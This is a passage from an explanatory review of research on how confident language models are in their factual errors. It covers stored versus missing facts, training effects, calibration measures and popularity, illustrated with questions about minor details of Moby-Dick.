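- the gap between that probability and the runner-up's
- semantic entropy, which is low when a model gives answers with the same meaning each time it is asked

For each measure, the researchers set the threshold for high certainty at the point that best separated right answers from wrong ones. By this standard, models were highly certain in 9–43% of their errors about known facts, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. The rate across all known facts is lower. If a model gets 10% of its known answers wrong under a new prompt and is highly certain in 40% of those cases, it makes highly certain errors on 4% of the facts it knows.

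The threshold for "highly certain" can also be low. In one test by Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, it was a first-token probability of 0.5 for Mistral, a small open model, and about a fifth of the model's errors passed it. In the version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, however, about a fifth of the errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.9. A system that declines to answer whenever the model is unsure would miss errors like these.

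### Does "knowing" depend on the test?

One could object that these studies measure different things, since a model could pass any one of their tests and fail the others. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues count a fact as known if a model can state it six times in a row. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* counts a fact as stored if the model can supply it after reading the surrounding text, and Ruscio and Thompson look for the fact's first token in the middle layers.

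*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge by how often a chosen scoring method ranks a right answer above a wrong one, so the measured amount depends on the method. The researchers asked three models about 1,700 questions, including who wrote a given work, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. One method scored the answers by the model's visible token probabilities, and another used a classifier trained on its internal states. Measured knowledge was on average 40% higher with the classifier than with the best method based on visible probabilities, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma.

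For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The six-answer test would almost certainly classify such a fact as unknown. But the researchers had to add the right answer to the list, and recognizing an answer is easier than producing it. It is debatable whether a fact that a model almost never states counts as knowledge.

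The choice of test can also change which kind of failure seems most common. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a model had to answer both the original and the reversed question. The stronger models missed only the reversed question for about 40–50% of the facts they failed to recall without reasoning. Asking only the original question would not have revealed these failures. *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) found that asking in other languages caused large drops in accuracy and substantial changes in models' internal states.

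The objection is a good reason not to quote a single figure for how many errors involve stored facts, but the distinction between stored and missing facts is still meaningful. Steering and reasoning both helped much more with facts that researchers had classified as known or stored. An internal state copied from a successful prompt corrected errors about the same fact but rarely about others. These results would be hard to explain if stored and missing facts were the same.

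### Rephrasing a question about a book

When a model gives a doubtful answer about a novel, changing only the style of the question is unlikely to help much on average. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* compared formal and conversational phrasings in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference. Those tests compared overall performance, so they could miss cases where a new phrasing helped with some facts and hurt with others. The other studies show that individual answers change with the phrasing.

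Adding details specific to the right passage is more promising, such as by asking for the surgeon aboard the English whaler whose captain lost an arm to Moby Dick. Reversing the question can also help, since models often answer better in one direction. Offering several possible answers can help too. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, most models did at least as well on reversed questions as on the originals when they could choose from a list. But if the reader's list leaves out the surgeon, Bunger, the model may simply pick the most plausible wrong name.

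Rewording the question can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. If the model names Bunger once and Stephen Maturin the next time, the reader knows that at least one answer is wrong but has to check the book to find out which.

Getting the same answer twice is only limited reassurance that it is correct. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues compared which questions from the Natural Questions dataset models got wrong under different styles of prompt. When they measured certainty by first-token probability, the overlap between two styles was 26–41% for highly certain errors, compared with 5–14% for random sets of errors of the same size. So the errors a model is most certain about are among the least likely to disappear when a reader rephrases the question.

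## Does learning some facts make a model overconfident about others?

The studies of stored and missing facts mostly examined finished models, so they can't show what made those models confident. To test whether learning some facts causes overconfidence about others, researchers have to control what a model learns, usually by training small models on invented people or by further training an existing model on chosen questions. These experiments show that learning can make a model overconfident, but often about subjects it has never seen.

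### Overconfidence about unseen people

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) adapted Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies. They trained a small model on biographies of 64,000 people, each with a unique name and six facts, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. They tested it on each person's facts, using sentences it had never seen used for that person, so it could not succeed by reciting a biography.

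The model learned in three stages. It first learned how common each answer was overall, such as the share of people born in Shanghai. Its performance then stalled at the level achievable by using those shares without any knowledge of individuals. The stall's length was almost proportional to the number of people. During the stall, the model developed the attention patterns it needed to retrieve facts about a name. In the third stage, it started to connect particular people with particular facts.

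The researchers also tested the model on 16,000 people they had left out of its training. Soon after the stall ended, the model became overconfident about these people too, which the researchers detected from its loss on the right answers. As an invented example, suppose there are 100 equally common universities. A model that knows nothing about a person does best by giving each university a 1% probability, for a loss of about 4.6. If it gives 90% to one arbitrarily chosen university and spreads the rest evenly, its average loss rises to about 6.8. A loss above that of an ideal model with no knowledge of the people therefore indicates overconfidence.

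This result counts against the simple claim about half-known books, because the model made its confident errors about people it had never seen. It had not been overconfident about those people before it learned about any individuals.

The model was still less confident about unseen people than about those in its training data. But its answers were mostly wrong for the first group and mostly right for the second, so the comparison doesn't show how confident it would be when wrong about someone it had partly memorized. In a run closer to that case, 8,000 "celebrities" out of 128,000 people appeared eight times as often as the rest. The model was confidently right about the celebrities and roughly 50% accurate on everyone else, but accuracy doesn't show how many of its errors were confident.

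### Facts that appear only once

The proof by Kalai and colleagues that models will get some birthdays wrong gives a statistical reason for some of these errors. Suppose the training text states 1,000 birthdays, and 200 of those statements are the only mention of that person's birthday. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of any further birthday statements would concern people whose birthdays the text had not mentioned at all. A model that matches the distribution of text will state such birthdays about as often. It can't work them out, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. In simplified form:

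share of false statements ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration

Miscalibration here is the difference between the total probability the model gives to its likelier statements and how often those statements occur. The full formula also subtracts small terms that shrink as the training data and the number of possible answers grow.

In their general proof, Kalai and colleagues compare writing statements with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. Any model can do this task by accepting statements to which it assigns more than a certain probability. The proof shows that the model's rate of false statements when writing must be at least about twice its rate of misjudgments, minus similar corrections. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore write false ones.

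We can learn little from the formula about the often-repeated details of a famous novel. Repetition makes a fact learnable, but it doesn't guarantee that a model has learned it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, discusses a similar case. Models have often invented book and article references, even though real ones usually appear many times, on personal web pages and in other publications. The researchers suggest that a neural network simply stores titles less reliably than a database does.

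Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether models make more false statements when more facts appear only once in training. They first trained very simple models, which choose each word or name from the one before it, on statements about films that listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As they raised the share of facts that appeared once from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. Small language models fine-tuned on 10,000 invented biographies also made more false statements when more of the facts appeared only once.

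Miao and Kearns then deliberately made a model overconfident. Late in the training of one small model, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times. Its calibration worsened, but its false statements fell by about 40%. They attribute this to the model becoming more likely to write about facts it had learned well and less likely to write about those it had barely learned. In two GPT-2 models, however, repeating examples late increased false statements, while repeating them early reduced them by 8–10%.

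These reductions occurred when the models wrote freely about any person they chose. When the researchers prompted the small model for a particular person's details, its accuracy stayed roughly the same. A question about the surgeon aboard the *Samuel Enderby* is like such a prompt, because the model can't switch to a better-known ship. A plot summary of *Moby-Dick* gives the model more choice, so it may keep to the famous scenes and avoid errors it would make if asked about the rest.

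### When guessing pays

Later training could reduce these errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests reward guessing. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined in 2025, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs L points and "I don't know" earns zero, answering pays only when:

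chance of being right > L ÷ (1 + L)

A one-point penalty sets this threshold at 50%, a three-point penalty at 75%, and a nine-point penalty at 90%.

The size of the penalty for wrong answers could determine which books a model makes errors about. Suppose its best guess has a 30% chance of being right for a partly memorized novel and a 2% chance for an unseen one. With no penalty, answering gives a higher expected score than declining for both novels. With a one-point penalty, declining is better for both. With a quarter-point penalty, answering is better only when the chance of being right is above 20%. A model maximizing its score would then answer only about the partly memorized novel, and 70% of those answers would be wrong. A mild penalty could therefore produce the suspected pattern of errors about half-known books, even if the model judges its own chances perfectly.

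In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models from late 2025 on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They had each model answer twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. The published scores imply that this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14%. It also cut right answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change.

Stating the grading rule in the question also helped, raising GPT-5's average score under the equivalent of a one-point penalty from 0.05 to 0.18 without the second answer. Under the equivalents of three- and nine-point penalties, however, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. They were too ready to answer, even when told the penalty. It is harder to establish whether benchmark grading caused this, because the study did not train models under different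 grading rules.

### When self-judgment falls behind

A model whose training rewards avoiding errors still needs some way to tell what it can answer. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined whether this self-judgment stays accurate when a model learns new facts. They asked models, "Can you answer this question correctly?", measured the probability of "yes" relative to "no", and compared this score with whether the model's answer was right. An "illusion" is when a model judges that it can answer but gets the answer wrong, and an "omission" is when it judges that it can't but its answer would be right.

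The researchers fine-tuned seven models, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, on answers to trivia questions. Accuracy rose in all seven, by 2 to 12 percentage points, but in six of them the self-judgment became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The largest fall in AUROC was from 0.739 to 0.519, close to chance. Illusions became more common among the wrong answers of four models but less common in the other three, which made more omissions instead, so not all the models became overconfident.

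A separate experiment with Qwen2.5 7B compared 5,000 questions the model was taught with 1,000 held-out ones.

| Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught | 68.0% | 87.4% | 0.702 | 0.458 |
| Held-out | 67.2% | 54.6% | 0.688 | 0.519 |

After the training, the model judged that it could answer almost every question, even though it had become less accurate on the held-out ones. It was already overconfident before the training, with illusions on 68% of the held-out questions it got wrong.

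The size of the effect depends on the training recipe. In three repeat runs with a larger batch size, held-out accuracy fell to about 52%, but AUROC was 0.62 to 0.64, a much smaller decline. In the comparison of seven models, the same model's held-out accuracy rose by 7 points.

This is the most direct evidence that learning some answers can make a model overconfident about others. But the held-out questions were other trivia, not particularly related to the taught ones. The model may have learned to answer questions in this style regardless of topic, which would affect questions about obscure novels as much as questions about famous ones.

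The damage is also reversible. After teaching the seven models the new facts, Fu and colleagues trained them to judge their own answers. AUROC rose above its original level in every model, and most of the gain in accuracy remained. In a separate test, two older Llama 2 models stayed at chance even after this training.

Another of their tests suggests how a familiar book might raise a model's confidence. They took a version of Qwen2.5 7B trained to judge its own knowledge and put short pieces of text before 1,460 questions. Its average confidence was 0.67 after related words and 0.18 after unrelated ones. Related but false sentences raised its confidence from 0.60, its level with no added text, to 0.77, while accuracy fell by about one point. A question that mentions Ahab, whaling and the *Pequod* might similarly make a model more confident without helping it recall the surgeon's name. The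 researchers did not run this test on the original model, so the extra training may have created the sensitivity.

### Errors that spread from new facts

Fine-tuning can also make a model wrong about things it used to know. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not. They tested it on other facts that it had consistently gotten right. Accuracy on these peaked at 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Accuracy did not fall this way when they trained the model only on known facts.

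When learning some facts makes a model wrong about others, the cause seems to be interference between names that the model represents in similar ways. Kaplan and colleagues taught a model invented facts about two kinds of names. After learning that "Bergadena", an invented name that sounds like a city, is in Greece, the model made errors about real cities such as Milan. Random labels such as "Loc_fcfb42" caused almost no errors, even with a million new facts. Limited room for facts and a learned habit of answering regardless of knowledge don't explain this difference well, because the random labels also take up room and train the model to answer.

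Dang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, examined how far such errors spread. They first taught a model the birth years, death years, majors and universities of invented people. They then trained it to answer questions about all four kinds of fact, but for one kind they used only people it had never seen. On average, accuracy on known people dropped by 56.4% for that kind of fact and by 1.1% for the other three, while accuracy on real-world questions drawn from Wikidata dropped by 9.2% (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, preprint).

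The errors were worst when every example of a kind was new. A small number of new facts did much less damage if the model was also trained on known facts of the same kind. As the errors increased, the model's attention to the person's name weakened, and it relied more on the surrounding words. The equivalent in a question about the surgeon aboard the *Samuel Enderby* would be giving too much weight to "surgeon aboard" and too little to the ship's name, much as in overshadowing. Adding a few known facts at the end of training restored the attention to names and removed many of the errors.

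Both studies show that learning new facts can turn a model's right answers into wrong ones. Neither measured confidence, so they don't show that the model is more confident in these wrong answers than in its other mistakes.

### From invented people to novels

The biography experiments could apply to books in two ways. If an unseen person corresponds to an unseen novel, learning about *Moby-Dick* could make a model overconfident about novels it has never encountered. But an unseen person might instead correspond to Bunger, a character the model failed to learn in a novel it otherwise knows well, and then the same result would support the suspicion about half-known books. The experiments can't show which interpretation is right because the invented people don't belong to any larger work. Researchers could test this with invented novels by leaving some details out of one book, withholding another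 completely, and comparing the model's confidence in its errors about each.

The biographies also lack the connections between facts that a novel provides. A person's university doesn't help predict their birthplace, whereas a character's rank, ship and nationality may suggest a name. Such clues could help a model guess correctly, or make its wrong guesses more plausible. The models in these experiments only completed sentences, so the results don't show whether a chat model would decline to answer when it didn't recognize a name.

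Fine-tuning is even less like the way a model first learns a famous novel, because it concentrates on a few thousand facts, while pretraining mixes the novel with vast amounts of other text and returns to it many times. In experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, fine-tuning on new people erased much of what the model knew about the old ones within a few hundred steps. Mixing the old biographies back in reduced the damage. Further training on people the model had seen only rarely did not cause this loss, and it raised accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70%. More exposure to a novel the model partly knows should therefore mostly help, though pretraining can also erase passages that appear only early on, as it did in the Hubble models.

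The fine-tuning results are more relevant to what happens to that knowledge when developers later turn the model into an assistant. Kaplan and colleagues trained the small Qwen model on 15,000 ordinary instruction-and-reply examples, which contained facts only incidentally. Its accuracy on held-out facts ended 2.6 points below where it started and 7.4 points below the highest level in any of their runs. A model could therefore learn a detail of *Moby-Dick* in pretraining and lose it in later training, while still judging that it can answer.

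## Are models more confident when they are wrong about familiar things?

Fu and colleagues trained a model to judge its own knowledge and found that related words raised its confidence. They based their work on the psychologist Asher Koriat's theory that people judge whether they know an answer partly by how much related information comes to mind. If models do the same, they should be more confident in their wrong answers about famous works than in their wrong answers about obscure ones.

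The closest test of this idea used films, songs and basketball players. It found that a film's fame by itself has little effect on a model's confidence in a wrong answer. Confidence depends more on the link between the film and the wrong answer, and on how famous that answer is.

### Three measures of confidence

Token probability is the chance a model gives to each token of its answer. Most answers have several tokens, so researchers have to combine the probabilities, and the result depends on how they do it. Suppose a model gives 40% to the first token of a wrong name and 99% to each of the next two, because the first token makes the rest of the name obvious. The product of the three is 39%, but their average is 79%. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that many strings can express the same answer. When asked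 for the surgeon aboard the *Samuel Enderby*, a model may split its probability between "Bunger" and "Dr. Bunger", so a low probability for one doesn't always indicate doubt.

Stated confidence is the number a model gives when asked how sure it is. Any reader can ask for it, but it is a rough measure, and it also depends on whether the answer is attributed to the model or to a user. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models gave some wrong answers almost no confidence when a user proposed them, but up to 60% when the same answers appeared as their own.

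Agreement is the share of repeated answers with the same meaning. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked each question 50 times and had another model group the answers by meaning. If 40 of the 50 answers name Stephen Maturin as the surgeon, the model's confidence in Maturin is 80%.

These measures can give different results for the same model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) therefore argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that researchers should always state which measure they are testing.

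### Expected calibration error

To check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, researchers usually sort its answers into groups by confidence, often ten groups of equal width. They then compare the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right:

expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

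Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Its confidence averages 95% on 60 of the answers, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 55% on the other 40, of which 20 (50%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 and 5 percentage points, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

Calibration error changes somewhat with how answers are grouped, and it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. It also doesn't show how confident the model is when it is wrong. A model that gives every answer with 80% confidence might be right 70% of the time about a partly memorized novel and 5% of the time about an unseen one. Its calibration error would be 0.10 for the first novel and 0.75 for the second, but its confidence in its wrong answers would be 80% for both. A model can therefore be far more overconfident overall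 about unfamiliar books without being more confident in its wrong answers about them.

### Wrong answers about films, songs and basketball players

*Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) directly examines models' confidence in wrong answers. The researchers asked models who directed 10,964 films, who performed 2,157 songs and where 13,309 basketball players were born. The six models, all small or old by current standards, were ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version of November 2023), Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B, and three Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights. The researchers measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens, which can make a doubtful answer look fairly certain, as the invented name above shows. They left out questions that a model did not answer, so the results don't reflect differences in how often models abstained.

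The table shows ChatGPT's accuracy and average confidence. The last column gives confidence in wrong answers, averaged across all six models.

| Questions about | ChatGPT's accuracy | ChatGPT's confidence | Six models' confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 94.2% | 98.6% | 78.0% |
| Songs | 71.9% | 94.7% | 77.5% |
| Basketball players | 35.0% | 79.1% | 74.1% |

ChatGPT's overconfidence was about 4 points for films and 44 points for basketball players, the subject it answered least accurately. But the models' confidence in their wrong answers was nearly the same for all three subjects. This comparison is rough because the three question sets cover different kinds of fact.

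To find out what makes a model confident in a particular wrong answer, Ni and colleagues used three measures of popularity:

- the subject's popularity, meaning the number of Wikipedia pages in different languages linked to the film, song or player
- the popularity of the model's answer, measured in the same way
- co-occurrence, the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the answer

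These three measures overlap, since a famous film appears in more articles and so has more chances to appear alongside any given name. The researchers therefore calculated partial correlations, which show how closely confidence follows one measure after accounting for the other two. A value of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The table gives the range across models for wrong answers only. The basketball figures cover three models because the researchers excluded the Qwen2.5 models, which got too few of those questions right.

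| Questions about | Co-occurrence | Answer's popularity | Subject's popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.18 to 0.50 | −0.11 to 0.31 | 0.05 to 0.06 |
| Songs | 0.14 to 0.66 | −0.01 to 0.21 | −0.01 to 0.11 |
| Basketball players | −0.10 to 0.04 | −0.10 to 0.10 | 0.16 to 0.17 |

Ni and colleagues conclude that confidence in wrong answers depends mainly on how often the answer and the subject appear together. This is clearest for songs, where this co-occurrence had the strongest correlation with confidence in all six models. The same was true for films in ChatGPT and Llama, but in the four Qwen models the answer's popularity mattered slightly more. For basketball players, co-occurrence had almost no effect, probably because so few Wikipedia articles mention both a player and the player's birthplace.

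### What a famous title adds

The correlation with a film's own popularity is the most useful figure for books, because a film title resembles a book title. If a familiar title alone made a model confident, it should be noticeably more confident in its wrong answers about famous films. The correlation of 0.05 to 0.06 is positive in all six models but tiny. Squaring it shows that a film's popularity accounts for less than half of one percent of the remaining variation in confidence. Even the larger correlation for basketball players accounts for only about 3%.

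This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim about half-known books, in which recognizing the title is enough to raise a model's confidence. It is weaker evidence against a version in which a famous book supplies more plausible wrong answers. Many texts mention Starbuck, the first mate of the *Pequod*, alongside *Moby-Dick*. If a model wrongly named Starbuck in answer to a question about a minor sailor, the strong link between the name and the title could make it confident. The model would have no names linked in this way to a novel it had never seen.

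If a film's fame raises confidence only because more names appear alongside a famous title, a partial correlation that holds co-occurrence fixed would hide much of the effect. The total effect of fame could therefore be larger than 0.05 suggests. The films also weren't especially obscure. Half of those that ChatGPT got wrong had at least 18 linked Wikipedia pages, so the data are more useful for comparing known films with each other than with unseen ones. The study can't show that popularity causes the confidence because it only observed finished models.

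### Are the wrong answers themselves famous?

Ni and colleagues also report that wrong answers tend to be more popular than the right ones. Depending on the subject, about 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers were more popular than the correct one. The basketball data fit this pattern well, since the median wrong birthplace had 186 linked Wikipedia pages, compared with 75 for the right one, and ChatGPT kept giving the same cities.

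The film data suggest the opposite. When ChatGPT named the wrong director, the median wrong name had 5 linked pages, while the median right one had 21. Both findings can be true if the share for films was near the bottom of the range, since a share of 40% would mean that most wrong names were no more popular than the right ones. The researchers also gave a popularity of zero to any name they couldn't find in Wikidata, so directors whom ChatGPT invented or misspelled would lower the median.

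ChatGPT was much more accurate about films than about basketball players' birthplaces, which may explain the contrast. A model that has learned little about a subject may fall back on the most common answers, while one that has learned it well may confuse less famous people who have something in common. Errors about a partly memorized novel could follow the second pattern and involve minor characters instead of famous ones.

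### Correcting confidence with popularity

Right answers usually appear alongside the subject more often than wrong ones, so Ni and colleagues used popularity to correct the models' confidence. For each model and subject, they trained a small neural network on half of the answers. The network predicted whether an answer was right, using the model's original confidence and the three popularity measures. On the other half, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254, and expected calibration error fell from 0.356 to 0.050.

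Most of this improvement came from refitting the scores to known right and wrong answers, which doesn't require popularity. Isotonic regression, a standard method that adjusts only the original confidence, reduced confidence in wrong answers to 0.305 and calibration error to 0.038. Lowering every score would also reduce confidence in wrong answers. The better evidence for popularity is that it helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Adding co-occurrence to a network that used only confidence raised its AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877.

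The benefit varied by subject. For films, the full set of popularity measures cut confidence in wrong answers to 0.145, compared with 0.258 for isotonic regression. For basketball players, the figures were almost the same, 0.382 and 0.388.

This method could backfire on the minor details of a novel. Few Wikipedia articles are likely to mention both *Moby-Dick* and Bunger, so the correction might lower the model's confidence in the right surgeon. The correction might also raise confidence in a wrong answer such as Starbuck, who appears with the title much more often.

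### Other comparisons of familiar and unfamiliar subjects

In most of the other studies that compare results by popularity, confidence changes much less than accuracy. Abdallah and colleagues sorted answers to multiple-choice questions by the popularity of the option the model chose. Average confidence barely changed, staying between about 0.54 and 0.59, while accuracy fell from 0.45 for the least popular choices to 0.03 for the most popular. Accuracy fell so steeply partly because the researchers deliberately added wrong options that were more famous than the right one.

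*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) varied the popularity of the products that models were supposed to recommend, and measured how often the recommendations existed in the store's catalog. On Amazon data, the share fell from 52.1% to 28.2% for a Mistral model and from 50.0% to 40.0% for a Claude model as the target products became less popular. Average confidence barely changed, so the models were most overconfident about the obscure products. This is evidence against the idea that familiarity makes models overconfident, although recommending products is quite different from recalling a plot.

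The drop in confidence for less familiar subjects is clearer in biographies. In *SpanUQ* (2026), the average uncertainty of Qwen3-14B's statements was 0.16 for people whose Wikipedia pages had more than 100,000 views a month and 0.48 for those with fewer than 10,000. But these averages include true statements, which are probably more common in biographies of famous people, so they don't show that the model was more certain of its errors about famous people.

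Overconfidence is often worst for obscure subjects, perhaps because models are generally more overconfident on harder tasks. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and found that they stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. In one test, the models guessed the age at which a person would die and estimated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. On average, they gave a 34.2% chance of being within one year, but only 9.6% of guesses were that close. They gave an 80.5% chance of being within 20 years, and 92.0% of guesses were.

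Psychologists have long seen the same pattern in people, and the simplest explanation is that confidence falls as questions get harder, but by less than accuracy does. A model that behaved this way would be most overconfident about novels it has never seen, because questions about them are the hardest for it. It wouldn't necessarily be more confident in any single error about an unseen novel than in one about a half-known classic.

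### Calibration in current models

Developers publish little about how well calibrated their models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. Independent tests show that calibration differs greatly between models and between measures of confidence. The table gives expected calibration error on SimpleQA for two such measures, from Wang, Xiao and colleagues.

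| Model | Accuracy | Error, stated confidence | Error, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Grok 4.20 | 22.9% | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 0.60 | 0.51 |

For four of the five models, agreement among a model's repeated answers was a better guide to accuracy than its stated confidence. The exception was Claude, which often repeated the same wrong answer. Its most common answer made up 83.5% of its attempts on average, but it was right on less than half of the questions. The stated confidence figures may make models look somewhat worse than they are, because the researchers counted any reply without a readable confidence score as 100% confident.

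More recent models can still be badly overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in almost all its answers. In one set of 123 such answers, its average confidence was 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave a more powerful version of the same model 87 open problems in mathematics. On average, it estimated a 61.7% chance of solving each problem, but it solved only 10.3% of them. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models judged a writer's age. For five of them, stated confidence either didn't help to identify the right answers or tended to be higher for wrong answers.

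*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a calibration test, includes 50 multiple-choice questions about exact words in well-known texts, such as the fifth word of Chapter Seven of *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on these questions, while Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident. Both models should recognize the titles easily, so recognition alone doesn't determine whether a model is overconfident. Some other models refused many of the questions, mostly on copyright grounds, and *ConfidenceBench* scored each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence. The questions test verbatim memory, so a model could be better or worse calibrated on questions about the plot.

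The newest models can also give a useful estimate of how familiar they are with a writer. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the author of an unsigned text without searching the web. When Claude Fable 5.2 stated at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time. The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 each writer's name and asked how well it knew them. It correctly identified the author of 92% of stories by writers it said it knew well, 20% of those by writers it rated as moderately familiar, and none of the 91 by writers it said it did not know. Recognizing an author's style is a different task from recalling a plot, but a reader could similarly ask a model how well it knows a novel. If the pattern carries over, a rating of "moderately familiar" would be a reason to check its answers.

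## How do error rates compare for familiar, obscure and invented subjects?

Ni and colleagues found that a film's fame hardly changed how confident models were in a wrong answer, but they left out questions the models declined to answer. A fuller comparison has to count abstentions and include subjects the model has never seen. Invented names are useful because any biography a model gives for one is false.

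### Famous, obscure and invented athletes

The most direct comparison comes from *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, a July 2026 study of four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion weights. Brzezinka asked each model about 126 athletes: 42 famous in Poland, such as the footballer Robert Lewandowski, 42 real but obscure, and 42 with invented Polish-sounding names. Each model answered the same question, "Who is...? Answer in one sentence", five times per athlete.

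Claude Opus 4.8 graded the answers about famous athletes under two rules. Under the strict rule, it judged whether an answer was factually correct, and answers cut off by the length limit could fail. The lenient rule allowed cut-off sentences and harmless omissions, but an answer still had to get the athlete's identity and sport right and could not invent a major achievement. An athlete counted as fully correct only if all five answers passed.

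| Model | Fully correct, strict | Fully correct, lenient | Single answers wrong, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 | 43–65% |
| Bielik 4.5B | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 | 23–29% |
| Bielik 7B | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 | 18–26% |
| Bielik 11B | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 | 7–8% |

The last column is calculated from the number of athletes with at least three, four or five correct answers. It gives ranges because the study does not break down the athletes with fewer than three.

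In a typical error, the model identified a real athlete correctly and then added an invented title. Some answers credited Lewandowski with a world championship he never won. The 4.5B model gave the sprinter Ewa Swoboda a European indoor title from 2018, a year with no such championships. (The strict grading let that one through, so neither count is exact.)

The Bielik models gave a direct answer 99.88% of the time, including to questions about people who do not exist. The 11B model was asked about invented athletes 210 times and declined to answer only once, so nearly all its answers about them were wrong, compared with 7–8% of its answers about famous athletes. Because the models abstained so rarely, their error rates per question and per answer are practically the same, and both were lower for more familiar subjects.

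### Familiarity against reliability

The models' internal activity showed which names were familiar. Brzezinka measured how concentrated this activity was just before the answer began:

concentration = sum over all neurons in a layer of (neuron's share of the layer's squared activity)²

The concentration is 0.01 if 100 neurons share the activity equally and 1 if one neuron has all of it. Activity tended to be more spread out for unfamiliar names. Using the better of this measure and a closely related one, Brzezinka could separate famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.946 to 0.984, depending on the model. Separating famous athletes from obscure ones worked at least as well in nearly every model, so the strangeness of the invented names can't explain the result.

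Even the smallest model had this familiarity signal, although it was fully correct about only six famous athletes under the lenient rule. Recognizing a name is evidently much easier for a model than recalling the facts about the person.

The signal was a poor guide to which answers about famous athletes were right. In the 11B model, the concentration measures separated athletes it answered correctly from those it got wrong with an AUROC of at most 0.681. A classifier trained on the model's internal states reached 0.929, but the model got only nine of the famous athletes wrong, and results for the other models were inconsistent. Brzezinka describes these results as mostly negative. A developer could use the signal to flag a question about an invented footballer, but not to catch a championship wrongly credited to Lewandowski. Most errors about a partly memorized novel would also be hard to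 catch this way, because the title and main characters are familiar to the model.

Comparing repeated answers seemed to detect errors better. Brzezinka measured how much a model's five answers differed in meaning, and this distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 for the 4.5B model, 0.83 for the 7B and 0.87 for the 11B. But these figures cover all 126 athletes, 84 of whom were obscure or invented. In the 11B model, the same measure distinguished famous athletes from obscure ones with an AUROC of 0.93 and from invented ones with 0.83, an average of 0.88. It therefore identified right answers about as well as it identified famous people, so it is weak evidence that asking again would expose a false detail about someone famous. The larger models also answered more consistently about famous athletes, and sometimes repeated an invented detail.

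### The same questions for a model that declines

Brzezinka put the same questions to Google's Gemma-4-12B, which often declined to answer, so the prompt's demand for a one-sentence answer can't fully explain why Bielik almost never declined. The table counts athletes, not single answers. The "remaining" athletes are those for whom Gemma neither declined all five times nor answered correctly all five times.

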